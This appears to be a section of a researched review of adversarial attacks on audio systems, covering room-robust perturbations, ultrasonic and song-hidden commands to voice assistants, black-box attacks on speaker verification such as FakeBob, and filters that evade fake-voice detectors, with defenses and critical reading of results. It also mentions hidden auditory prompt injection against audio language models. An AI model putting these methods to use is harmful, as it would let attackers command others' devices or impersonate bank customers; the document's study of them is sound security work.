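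To hide these perturbations, they computed the thresholds from the clean recording, without the echoes. They reasoned that convolution multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, so a room changes the speech and the perturbation alike, and a perturbation hidden before playback should remain roughly hidden afterwards. The argument is approximate because it requires most of the echo's energy to fall within one frame.

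| Clips | Exact transcript in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise (clean clips in the same test) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 31.37% | |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 66% (19%) |
| Hidden, not built for rooms | 0% | 23% (19%) |
| Built for rooms, not hidden | 62.96% | 100% (6%) |
| Built for rooms and hidden | 49.65% | 83% (6%) |

The perturbations built for rooms made Lingvo output the attacker's exact sentence about twice as often as it transcribed ordinary speech exactly in the same rooms. Allowing somewhat louder perturbations raised the attacks' success rate only to 64.64%.

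None of the four kinds of adversarial example was both inaudible and robust. The words "imperceptible" and "robust" in the paper's title describe different sets of sounds, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. People judged the hidden room versions less distorted than the unhidden ones 91% of the time, but 19% of the perturbations built for rooms stopped working during the hiding process. The 49.65% success rate appears to cover only the remaining 81%, in which case the rate for all clips would be about 40%.

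Listeners also reported noise in 19% of the clean clips in one listening test and 6% in the other. Qin and colleagues suggest that listeners who had heard obviously noisy clips became more confident that the clean ones were clean. The percentages for noise are therefore not strictly comparable between the two tests, but this effect is too small to explain the gap between 23% and 83%.

Qin and colleagues did not play the sounds through a loudspeaker. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) repeats this criticism and combines a hearing model with randomly sampled room echoes to address it. By then, other researchers had attacked real devices through loudspeakers, but their perturbations were generally easier to hear.

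### Can a simple filter remove them?

A recogniser does not need sounds that people cannot hear, so it could discard a perturbation below the hearing threshold. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) object in *AdvReverb* that a simple filter easily removes perturbations hidden this way. For the same reason, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) left masking out of their comparison of attack methods in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*.

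*Dompteur*, a defense whose developers included Schönherr, computes the hearing thresholds for each recording and deletes every component at or below them, along with frequencies outside the main range of the human voice. The developers retrained Kaldi on the filtered sound, then attacked the system with full knowledge of the filter and no limit on noise. The attacks still succeeded, but with an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, and a test with 355 listeners confirmed that people could easily tell the results from clean speech. With very aggressive filtering, the developers could no longer find any adversarial examples, but Kaldi also became less accurate on ordinary speech.

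The worked frame suggests why some attacks survive the filter. The filter deletes a component only if everything at that frequency is inaudible. It would delete a weak perturbation at 2,000 Hz, where the tone masks it and nothing else is present. At 1,000 Hz, the perturbation and the tone share one component far above the threshold, so the filter keeps that component along with the attacker's change to it.

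Schönherr and colleagues had tried a simpler defence in 2018, compressing their own adversarial examples to MP3 before feeding them to Kaldi. This garbled the hidden command but did not restore the original transcript. They predicted that training a recogniser on MP3 files would only shift the weakness into the audible range, and the *Dompteur* results largely support this. Filtering is therefore a good objection to the claim that perturbations can stay inaudible against a recogniser built to ignore inaudible sound, but a weaker objection to attacks on ordinary recognisers, which have no such filter.

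### Making the perturbation sound like a room

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared masking with limits on peak and on total energy, in attacks on a keyword spotter, a speaker identification system and a speech recogniser. In all nine combinations, including those with masking, the success rate approached 100% only as they loosened the constraint and the sound quality fell.

They concluded that an attacker might do better with a change people can hear but will not find strange. Their attack cuts a recording into pieces that match its speech sounds and convolves each piece with a short filter, rather than adding a signal. Each filter starts as a real room impulse response, and the optimisation penalises departures from one, so the result sounds like speech in a slightly echoing room. According to *ClearMask* (2025), which covers the same effect in a defence against voice cloning, research by Haas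 found that people cannot distinguish echoes that die away quickly.

This attack succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on all three kinds of system. In a listening test, people trying to tell adversarial clips from clean ones had an equal error rate of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the point where people mistake clean clips for adversarial ones as often as the reverse.

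Chen, Wang and colleagues later used a similar method to make audio language models follow hidden instructions. For speech, they report an average SNR of 29.27 dB, compared with 22.15 dB for an additive attack with an energy penalty. The comparison favours their method because they measured its distortion against a copy of the recording that already had the echo, so the echo did not count as a change. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a 2026 conference paper, moves further from small perturbations by choosing music that suits the attack and modelling what listeners pay attention to.

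## Voice assistants attacked through loudspeakers, 2015–2020

A voice assistant such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa keeps its microphone on and waits for a wake word. It typically sends the sound that follows to the company's servers for transcription, then acts on the text. An attacker can give the device commands through any nearby loudspeaker without breaking into it. But the attacker can't give the recogniser a sound file directly, as Carlini and Wagner did, and the owner may hear the command.

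Between 2015 and 2020, researchers tried to give voice assistants commands that their owners would not recognize. They garbled the commands to sound like noise, raised them above the range of human hearing, or hid them in music. Only the commands hidden in music are adversarial examples in the strict sense, because a listener still hears essentially the original song.

### Garbled commands

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposed the first of these attacks. The method computes the mel-frequency cepstrum of a clearly spoken command and rebuilds a sound from it. This discards detail that people rely on to understand words but that a recogniser working from the cepstrum never uses. Gong and Poellabauer later objected to this conversion because it damages speech, but this attack damaged the speech on purpose.

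The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a way to see what it transcribes. If the recogniser misses the garbled command, the attacker changes the conversion to keep more detail. If the recogniser transcribes the command correctly, a person listens to it, and if that person understands the words, the attacker keeps less detail and tries again.

Carlini, Mishra, Vaidya and colleagues repeated the attack under more realistic conditions in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016). They put an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's speech recogniser, about three metres from the loudspeakers in a conference room. Other loudspeakers played applause or the noise of a casino, classroom or shopping mall, 15 dB quieter than the commands. Paid participants transcribed the same commands online.

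| Command | Phones, clear version | Phones, garbled version | Listeners, clear version | Listeners, garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Switch to airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Emergency call | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well for the wake phrase, which the phones recognised as reliably as before but most people did not understand. It failed for the emergency call, which nearly every listener understood. About a quarter of listeners understood each of the other two commands. Listeners could replay the clips and earned a bonus for each correct answer, so an owner who was not expecting a command would probably understand less. The phones stopped recognising speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the command was less than 5 dB above the noise.

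The team also built a white-box version, and people in their tests could not understand its commands. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *CommanderSong* that the target used a Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical method that describes each speech sound by a combination of bell curves. The result is therefore not evidence about deep networks, although it is sometimes mistaken for an early attack on a neural network. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) criticised hidden-command attacks in general for depending on knowledge of one model and on particular microphones and loudspeakers, and presented an attack meant to avoid both limits.

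### Commands too high to hear

Phone microphones are meant to record sounds up to about 20,000 Hz, the upper limit of human hearing, and a filter behind the microphone removes anything higher. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) got commands past the filter by exploiting a flaw in the microphone.

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure s. A real one, with its amplifier, also responds slightly to the square of the pressure:

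voltage = A · s + B · s²

The attacker takes a spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Everything in this sound lies above 20,000 Hz if f is high enough, so people hear nothing. Squaring it gives

s² = ½ · (1 + 2m + m²) · (1 + cos(4πft))

The part multiplied by the cosine lies at even higher frequencies, and the filter removes it together with A · s. It keeps B · (½ + m + ½m²), which contains the command m at its ordinary, audible frequencies. The ½m² term is distortion. If m is a pure tone, this term adds a second tone at twice the frequency and a quarter of the amplitude. Zhang and colleagues checked the principle with a 2,000 Hz tone on a 20,000 Hz carrier, and both microphones they tested produced a signal at 2,000 Hz.

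The filter can't prevent this, because the shift happens before the signal reaches it. The recogniser works as intended and correctly transcribes a somewhat distorted command.

The test results also suggest that the attack depends on the hardware. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 devices with seven speech recognisers, including phones, a watch, laptops, an Amazon Echo loudspeaker and an Audi car. The attack worked on the Echo from 165 cm. On iPhones running Siri, the greatest distance for giving commands ranged from 4 cm to 175 cm, depending on the model. The software had some influence, since one recogniser accepted commands from 30 cm and another on the same phone from 16 cm.

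These distances required laboratory equipment that produced 125 dB of ultrasound, measured 10 cm from the loudspeaker. A portable version, made from a phone with less than three dollars' worth of added parts, reached 27 cm. Background noise also made longer commands less reliable. An Apple Watch responded to the inaudible wake phrase every time in simulated office noise and 90% of the time in street noise, but its response rate for a command to switch on airplane mode fell from 100% to 30%.

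Because the flaw is in the microphone, the direct fix is a better one. The iPhone 6 Plus already had a microphone that resisted well. The phone accepted no ultrasonic commands and could be woken only from 2 cm away. For devices already sold, Zhang and colleagues suggested software that looks for traces of the conversion. Their classifier was correct on all 14 recordings in a very small test. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, describes a later detector called EarArray, which detected 99% of inaudible commands by using the fact that ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound.

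### What a room does to a perturbation

A garbled or ultrasonic command contains the whole command, so it can lose some detail on the way to the recogniser and still work. An adversarial perturbation is more fragile because it is a set of small changes whose effects have to add up, and each stage between the file and the recogniser alters them. A loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, cuts off others, and adds noise that depends on what it is playing. A microphone does much the same, and both vary by model.

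The room adds echoes. If h is the room's impulse response, the microphone receives, at sample n,

recorded(n) = sum over m of x(m) · h(n − m)

where x is the sound that the loudspeaker plays.

If a single echo is half as strong as the direct sound and travels 1.7 metres farther, it arrives 5 milliseconds later. A component of the perturbation at 1,000 Hz completes exactly five cycles in that time, so the echo raises it to 1.5 times its strength. A component at 1,100 Hz completes five and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels it and leaves half its strength. If the microphone moves so that the echo's extra distance grows by 17 cm, the first component drops to half and the second rises to about 1.5 times. A perturbation that depends on the exact balance between them may work in one position and fail in the other.

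To make adversarial audio work after a room has distorted it, attackers usually optimise it across many random rooms, a method called expectation over transformation. Qin and colleagues used simulated rooms, while other researchers played their sounds through real loudspeakers.

### Commands hidden in songs

Yuan and colleagues wanted a sound that people would choose to play themselves, so they hid commands in songs. They had full access to Kaldi. They generated the command with a text-to-speech program, noted the sequence of speech units b that Kaldi found in it, and changed the song until Kaldi found the same sequence there:

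minimise ‖g(x + δ) − b‖ with no sample of δ larger than a fixed limit

where g returns the most probable unit in each frame. (The formula as printed subtracts the units' index numbers, which have no meaningful order, so the program presumably compared probabilities.) To change less of the song, they also shortened the speech sounds in the command. According to the paper, people typically need six or more frames to recognise a speech sound, but most recognisers need only three or four.

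CommanderSong (2018) hid 12 commands in 26 songs, producing more than 200 adversarial examples. All of them worked when fed to Kaldi as audio files, with average signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 18.6 dB. The first version for playback was optimised with noise recorded from one particular loudspeaker, so it might have worked only with that loudspeaker. Optimising with random noise instead made the songs work with three different loudspeakers.

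Yuan and colleagues knew of no commercial assistant built on Kaldi, so as a substitute they recorded the songs with an iPhone 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker and passed the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate ranged from 60% to 96% across two commands and three loudspeakers. They define success rate as the share of the command's words that Kaldi got right, so 90% doesn't mean that nine plays in ten would have triggered the command. The SNRs were 1.3 and 1.7 dB. They call this a "slightly bigger perturbation", but at these SNRs the perturbation has about 70% of the song's power.

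In their survey of 204 people, nobody identified a hidden command, even after hearing a song several times. But 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs built for loudspeaker playback, compared with 15% to 28% for the file versions, depending on the type of music. 40% thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself.

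Some of the songs also fooled a commercial recogniser from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, although Yuan and colleagues could not inspect it. Its phone app recognised two of three commands every time and never recognised the third. The app also recognised a hidden command from a YouTube video, with the loudspeaker up to half a metre from the phone, and from an FM radio. None of the songs they tried fooled DeepSpeech. This fits a general pattern, explained in a later section, that perturbations rarely transfer between speech recognisers.

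In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech itself through the air. They kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce, averaged over 615 impulse responses recorded in real rooms, and added random noise:

minimise the average, over rooms h and noise w, of [loss(h ∗ (x + band(δ)) + w, t) + ε · ‖δ‖]

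where h ∗ adds the echoes of room h and band() removes everything outside the chosen frequency range. They then tested which of the three measures mattered. Without the range limit or without the noise, no attack worked. Without the room responses, attacks succeeded only with a perturbation louder than the music, at SNRs of about −4 dB. With all three, the SNRs for the same phrase were 9.3 dB in a cello piece and 11.8 dB in a pop song.

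They tried three phrases in each of the two pieces. For all six combinations, they found an adversarial example that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as the phrase in all ten plays, both from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and from an FM radio. The SNRs ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, and one compared the sound to a bad Skype connection. Nobody heard the phrase without prompting.

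Yakura and Sakuma's 100% success rate describes the best of many candidates, chosen by testing them in the same room. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that always worked. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) object in *Imperio* that this requires access to the room and ties the attack to it. The objection is partly unfair because the optimisation used impulse responses from other rooms, but the playback did determine which version was reported.

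### One perturbation for any room

Schönherr and colleagues tried to make adversarial examples for Kaldi that would work in rooms the attacker had never seen. Their program describes a room by ten numbers: its length, width and height, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the time sound takes to fade by 60 dB. It draws new numbers at random every few optimisation steps, computes the echoes and continues.

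They then played the sounds in a laboratory with adjustable echoes, placing the microphone about three metres from the loudspeaker. They made 20 adversarial examples for each setting, played them five times each, and counted those that Kaldi transcribed with no wrong words. The columns show how many samples of echo the simulation included.

| Time for the sound to fade | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
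|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Segmental SNR of the examples | 7.6 dB | 7.7 dB | 3.2 dB |

Simulating longer echoes helped in the room with the most echo but made the perturbations much louder. Hiding the perturbations with the group's earlier hearing model reduced the successes in the room with the least echo to 0, 0 and 2. Qin and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulation.

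In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two of the 20 examples worked when nothing stood between loudspeaker and microphone. With the direct path blocked, the only success was in the office, with the loudspeaker outside the room and the door open. *Imperio* also measured word error rates at distances up to six metres. Another attack succeeded at that distance without a line of sight, according to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*.

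Schönherr and colleagues were surprised to find that examples built for random rooms did better than examples built for the actual laboratory, and concluded that an attacker gains nothing from knowing the room. The word error rates support this. For speech, for instance, the rate was 42.2% with the random-room examples and 65.0% with the laboratory ones. But Schönherr and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the transcript is perfect, and by that measure the two methods did equally well, each with six successes out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong.

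A one-in-ten success rate is low, but the attacker in this scenario can prepare many examples and needs only one to work. The attack also requires the recogniser's parameters, which no company publishes for its assistant.

### From open models to commercial assistants

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked assistants whose recognisers they could not inspect. Songs made with the *CommanderSong* method rarely transferred. Google's online transcription service recognised only an occasional word, and Amazon's recognised even less. An improved version of the method produced a few songs that worked on the online services, but its success rate was low there and even lower on the devices themselves.

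Training a surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues had done with images, was not enough either, because a speech recogniser is much harder to copy than a classifier of handwritten digits. A surrogate trained with about 5,100 queries and 24 hours of audio produced attacks that transferred to Google's service only 25% of the time.

Chen and colleagues therefore copied only the small part they needed, which was how the target responds to a handful of commands, and borrowed the rest from an unrelated public model:

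1. They chose ten commands for each target and had text-to-speech programs say them in 14 voices, at varied speeds and with added noise.
2. They sent the clips to the company's online transcription service and kept those that it transcribed correctly with high confidence. This took about 1,500 queries.
3. They trained a small recogniser on these clips and some ordinary speech.
4. They changed a song to fool a large Kaldi model, continued from the result on the small surrogate, and alternated between the two.
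5. From time to time they checked the song with the online service, more often as it recognised more words of the command. They then played the successful versions to the real device.

The large model moves the song towards features that recognisers share, and the surrogate adjusts it to the target. In one attack on Amazon's service, the transcript was at first unrelated to the two-word command, then contained one of the words, and finally contained both. The method relies on the online service and the assistant using the same recogniser, which Chen and colleagues doubted only for Amazon.

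*Devil's Whisper* attacked Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and the Amazon Echo with commands hidden in songs, and at least one song worked for 98% of the commands. Siri had no public transcription service, so the paper tested it with songs made for other systems and reported that some worked. In the listening study, nobody who heard a song once could identify the command. The paper's website warns that the commands become easier to hear once a listener knows what they are, so a demonstration that prints the command beside the clip is a poor test of whether an unprompted listener would notice it.

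Chen and colleagues based the 98% success rate on a generous criterion, counting a song as successful if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. A song that works on one play in ten would pass this test about 82% of the time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), which presents a rival method, puts the success rate of *Devil's Whisper* on sound files at about 50%. The same comparison confirms that *Devil's Whisper* needs relatively few queries, since an earlier black-box attack on a speech recogniser had needed about 300,000 and succeeded less than 40% of the time.

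### How serious was the threat?

The success rates reported for adversarial examples played through loudspeakers are not comparable, because each team counted something different.

| Attack | Target | Distance | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, through a phone's microphone | 1.5 m | 60% to 96% | Share of words transcribed correctly |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | 100% | Exact phrase in all ten plays, for the best of many versions |
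| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | About 3 m | 0 to 5 of 20 examples | Exact phrase |
| Chen and colleagues | Commercial assistants | 5 to 200 cm assumed | 98% of commands | Two successes in up to 30 plays |

How much the low success rates matter depends on the attacker's plan. Someone who can put a loudspeaker a metre from an Echo in an empty room doesn't need an adversarial example, because an ordinary synthetic voice would work. Hiding the command helps only when somebody is there to hear it. But a song with a hidden command, played on the radio or in a popular video, could reach many devices at once and do harm even if it worked on very few of them. No team tested an attack on that scale.

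Wake words provide little protection because they are public and usually the same for every customer, and manufacturers train the devices to recognize them. In the experiments with garbled and ultrasonic sound, devices generally recognized the wake phrase more easily than the commands. Siri also checked whether the voice saying the wake phrase resembled the owner's, but Zhang and colleagues trained a phone on one synthetic voice and then woke it with 35 of 89 others. They also woke a phone with a wake phrase spliced together from pieces of other words. Once awake, Siri did not check the voice that gave the command.

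Confirmations are a better defense. Carlini and colleagues proposed having the device notify the owner whenever it accepts a command, or ask a question that the speaker has to answer. Notifications don't help when the owner is away, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make them harder to notice by first telling the device to lower its volume or dim its screen. A question that changes each time would stop a recorded sound but slow down every request. One compromise is to ask only before risky actions, such as opening a door or paying for something. Carlini and colleagues also trained a classifier that detected their own garbled commands with 99.8% accuracy.

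The research papers contain little about how manufacturers responded. Yuan and colleagues reported their attack to iFLYTEK, and Chen and colleagues contacted the makers of the assistants, but both teams were still waiting for answers when they wrote their papers. The products have changed a good deal since then, with Google replacing Google Now and Microsoft retiring Cortana, so none of the success rates above describes an assistant on sale in 2026.

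Garbled, ultrasonic and adversarial commands are publicly known only from researchers' demonstrations, while the documented incidents involve ordinary speech. In 2014, a Microsoft advertisement set off viewers' Xbox consoles when an actor gave a voice command. In January 2017, a news presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers' devices responded. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because unnoticed commands would rarely be reported, but it is consistent with attackers having easier methods.

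More recent tests don't suggest that over-the-air attacks have become easy. Protopopov's white-box attack of 2026, described above, still failed in more than half of its playbacks. The potential damage has grown more clearly than the success rate, because an attacker can do far more with a hidden command to a voice agent that can use a mailbox or a bank account than with one to a smart speaker in 2020.

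## Speaker verification, fake-voice detection and copyright matching

Speaker verification decides whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Siri uses a simple form of it to check who said the wake phrase, and banks use it to confirm customers' identities over the phone. A verifier should be easier to fool than a speech recogniser, because it has only two possible answers and the attacker needs only one of them. Synthetic-speech detectors and copyright matchers are vulnerable in the same way, since one wrong answer lets a fake voice or a pirated song through.

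### How a verifier decides

A customer enrols by speaking a few phrases. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, having learned in training to give recordings of the same person similar lists. The system stores the average, v. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the network computes the embedding u of the new recording, and the system compares the two:

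similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when they are drawn as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, for example when a cold changes their voice.

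Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the customer's enrolment phrases give (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.9), so that v is (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.7. An impostor's recording gives (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.6, so the system rejects it. A perturbation that moves the impostor's embedding to (0.987, 0.16) raises the similarity to 0.72, and the system accepts the recording. The embedding has turned by only 9 degrees and is still 44 degrees away from v.

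A very quiet added sound could raise the similarity from 0.60 to 0.72. Suppose a three-second clip has 48,000 samples, and changing any one of them by one 16-bit unit shifts the similarity up or down by 0.00000025. Moving every sample by 10 units in the direction that raises the similarity adds 48,000 × 10 × 0.00000025 = 0.12. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the shifts would mostly cancel, typically leaving a change of about 0.0005.

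Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier adversarial examples against speaker verification when they wrote *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. Their network followed the design above, with a last step that turns the similarity into a probability. They trained versions of it on two speech datasets, YOHO and NTIMIT, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method.

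| Speech collection | Network's input | Impostors accepted, original | Impostors accepted, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO | Mel spectrogram | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO | Mel-frequency cepstrum | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT | Mel spectrogram | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT | Mel-frequency cepstrum | 1.73% | 82.08% |

In these white-box tests, the researchers altered the network's input directly, so they did not need to produce playable sound. For two transfer tests, they rebuilt waveforms from the altered spectrograms. The share of impostors accepted rose from 12% to 46% for a network trained on different recordings, and from 16% to 46% for one that used a different input representation. Converting to sound and back probably caused some of these errors, because the second network had accepted only 4.88% of impostors before any conversion.

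In the listening test, people heard an original clip and an adversarial clip and had to say which one a third clip matched. They were right 54% of the time. But both clips had gone through the conversion, so the test shows only that the perturbation was hard to hear on top of any damage from the conversion. The networks were also weak verifiers, with an accuracy of 82% to 88% on ordinary speech, which Kreuk and colleagues attributed to a small training set.

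### FakeBob

A bank does not publish its verifier's parameters or its threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, presented FakeBob, an attack for someone who can submit recordings and see only the score and the decision. For a verifier with score S and threshold θ, FakeBob minimises

loss(x) = max(θ − S(x), −κ)

while keeping every sample's change below a fixed limit. The loss falls until the score exceeds the threshold by κ, a safety margin. A larger κ makes the result more likely to fool other systems but requires a louder perturbation.

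To estimate θ, the system's hidden acceptance threshold, the program starts with a recording that the system rejects. Suppose the recording scores 1.00 and θ is 1.45. The program alters the recording until it scores 1.10. The system still rejects it, so the program aims for 1.20, then 1.30, and so on. Somewhere between 1.40 and 1.50 the system accepts the recording, and the program takes the score at that moment as its estimate. The estimate can be slightly too high but never too low, so a recording that reaches it will be accepted. In the experiments, a true threshold of 1.45 gave an estimate of 1.47 after about ten minutes.

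FakeBob also has to estimate the gradient. It adds faint random noise u₁, u₂, … to the current recording, submits the m noisy copies and weights each noise by the loss it produced:

gradient ≈ 1/(m · σ) × sum over j of loss(x + σ · uⱼ) · uⱼ

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The noises come in opposite pairs, u and −u. If adding u gives a loss of 0.42 and subtracting it gives 0.40, the pair contributes 0.02 · u, and the next step moves against u. If the two losses are equal, the pair cancels out. Each round of the attack used 50 queries.

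Chen and colleagues attacked three kinds of speaker recognition in Kaldi: a neural network and two older statistical methods, one of which they still considered the state of the art for this task. They also attacked two commercial services, Talentedsoft from China and Microsoft Azure. The attacks covered verification and open-set identification, in which the system either names one of several enrolled people or rejects the voice.

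| System | Method | Accepted as the target | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, statistical verifiers | Scores | 99% | About 31.5 dB |
| Talentedsoft, verification | Scores | 100% | Not given |
| Azure, identification | Transfer | 26% | 6.8 dB |
| Azure, identification | Transfer, louder | 34% | 2.2 dB |
| Azure, verification | Transfer | 1 of 200 attempts | About 9 dB |

The Talentedsoft result is the most convincing because the service wrongly accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors, yet the attack succeeded every time, after an average of 2,500 queries. The Kaldi verifiers were easier targets because their thresholds already let in about one impostor in ten. Attacks across genders took longer. Against one Kaldi system for open-set identification, they needed about 140 rounds, compared with 32 within one gender.

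Azure returned no scores, so the researchers built the perturbations on a Kaldi model and relied on them transferring to Azure. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8 dB, the perturbation has almost half the amplitude of the speech and is easy to hear. For verification, the paper reports a success rate of 10%, but this counts only the ten recordings that Azure judged. Azure returned a noise error for the other 190, so the success rate per attempt was 0.5%. A crude noise check apparently stopped most of this attack, although Chen and colleagues suspect that it also rejects legitimate users in noisy places.

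For the playback tests, the researchers played the clips through a loudspeaker, recorded them with a phone and submitted the recordings. Against one Kaldi identification system, all the attacks worked at up to one metre, 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. Azure accepted 70% of the recordings, but the researchers had played only clips that already worked on Azure as files, so the attack succeeded for roughly 18% of all the clips they had made for it.

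Listeners heard noise in 84.8% of the adversarial clips that still worked after playback, compared with 10.7% of ordinary recordings. In a second test, they judged whether two clips came from the same speaker. They said "same" for 54.6% of pairs that included an adversarial clip and 53.7% of ordinary pairs, so people did not hear the victim's voice that the system recognised. For the clips that still worked after playback, however, they answered "different" for 54.0% of pairs, compared with 42.2% of ordinary pairs, which suggests that the louder perturbations in these clips began to change the voice.

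### Parrot training

An attacker can easily send thousands of queries to an online service, but not to a smart speaker in someone's home. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to need no queries to the target and only eight seconds of the victim's speech. The attacker uses voice conversion software and the short sample to turn public recordings of other speakers into many synthetic sentences in the victim's voice, called parrot speech. Duan, Qu and colleagues trained six surrogate models on this speech and looked for a perturbation that fooled all six.

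The attack added pitch-shifted everyday sounds, such as a brook or hail, instead of noise, because people can hear them without suspecting an attack. The optimiser adjusted only how much of each sound to mix in, balancing the surrogate models' loss against listeners' predicted rating of the clip.

On four open-source verifiers, 51% to 57% of attempts succeeded when the attacker's speaker and the victim had the same gender, and 47% to 49% when their genders differed. FakeBob succeeded in 3% to 8% of same-gender attempts. This is so far below the 99% reported in its own paper that the comparison probably ran FakeBob without the target's scores. If so, the lower figures measure how well its attacks transfer between models, not its best performance.

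Duan and colleagues also played their clips to real devices from half a metre away.

| Device and task | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo, verification | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Amazon Echo, identification | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Google Home, verification | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Apple HomePod, verification | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

These figures are rough because each cell covers only twelve attempts, and the enrolled "owners" were text-to-speech voices. But the attack outperformed all others in the comparison, and replacing parrot training with an ordinary surrogate cut the average from 53.1% to 31.3%. Attacks using two seconds of speech were much weaker than those using eight (21.3% versus 55.2% in one test on open-source systems), but using sixteen seconds added little.

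An attacker who can clone the victim's voice well enough to train surrogates could also play the clone to the device. Chen and colleagues reply that a relative in the room might recognise the cloned voice and become suspicious, whereas an adversarial example still sounds like somebody else. If nobody is listening, the clone works just as well and is much simpler. Many systems therefore add a detector that tries to tell whether a voice is synthetic.

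### Detectors of synthetic speech

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, rebuilt strong detectors from a 2019 competition and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. All the detectors failed in the white-box tests, and perturbations built on one detector also worked on others. The literature review in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) also describes strong transfer between detectors of different designs. Perturbations transfer much less readily between speech recognisers. One likely reason is that a detector gives a yes-or-no answer, so a transferred perturbation only has to shift its output in roughly the right direction.

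An attacker who has to fool both a speaker verifier and a fake-voice detector can't add noise freely, because the verifier must still accept the fake as the victim's voice. *Malafide* (2023) optimises the weights of a short filter so that the filtered fake passes as real speech. Each output sample is a weighted sum of 257 input samples, about 16 milliseconds of sound. The combined error rate of the verifier and detector rose to 11.2% with one detector, 7.0% with another, and 1.6% with a third that was pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Longer filters damaged the voice so much that the verifier no longer accepted it.

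*Malacopula* (2024) instead filters fake speech to fool the verifier. The filter made all three tested verifiers easier to fool, especially the one used to compute it. But the filtered speech sounded bad, with quality ratings mostly between 1 and 2, compared with 3 or 4 for the unfiltered fakes, and detectors spotted it easily. Each paper's filter targets either the verifier or the detector, and neither paper's results suggest that a single lightweight filter can fool both.

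ASVspoof 5, a competition for building detectors, included both filters. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe it as the first edition of the series to contain adversarial attacks. Seven of the 16 kinds of fake in the final test used one or both filters, and the training and development data contained none, so the competitors' systems met them unprepared. The organisers scored detectors by

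cost = 1.9 × (share of real speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The factor comes from assuming that one recording in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting real speech. Because fakes are assumed to be rare, the false-alarm rate still counts nearly twice as much as the rate of accepted fakes.

Without a detector, the organisers' speaker verifier had an error rate of 5% when separating the right speaker from other real people, and a much higher one when it faced fakes. Applying a Malacopula filter made the weakest kind of fake more threatening. Overall, the attacks badly degraded the baseline detectors' performance, and the entries from 54 teams did substantially better. These overall results pool filtered and unfiltered fakes, so they provide little evidence of how much the filters added.

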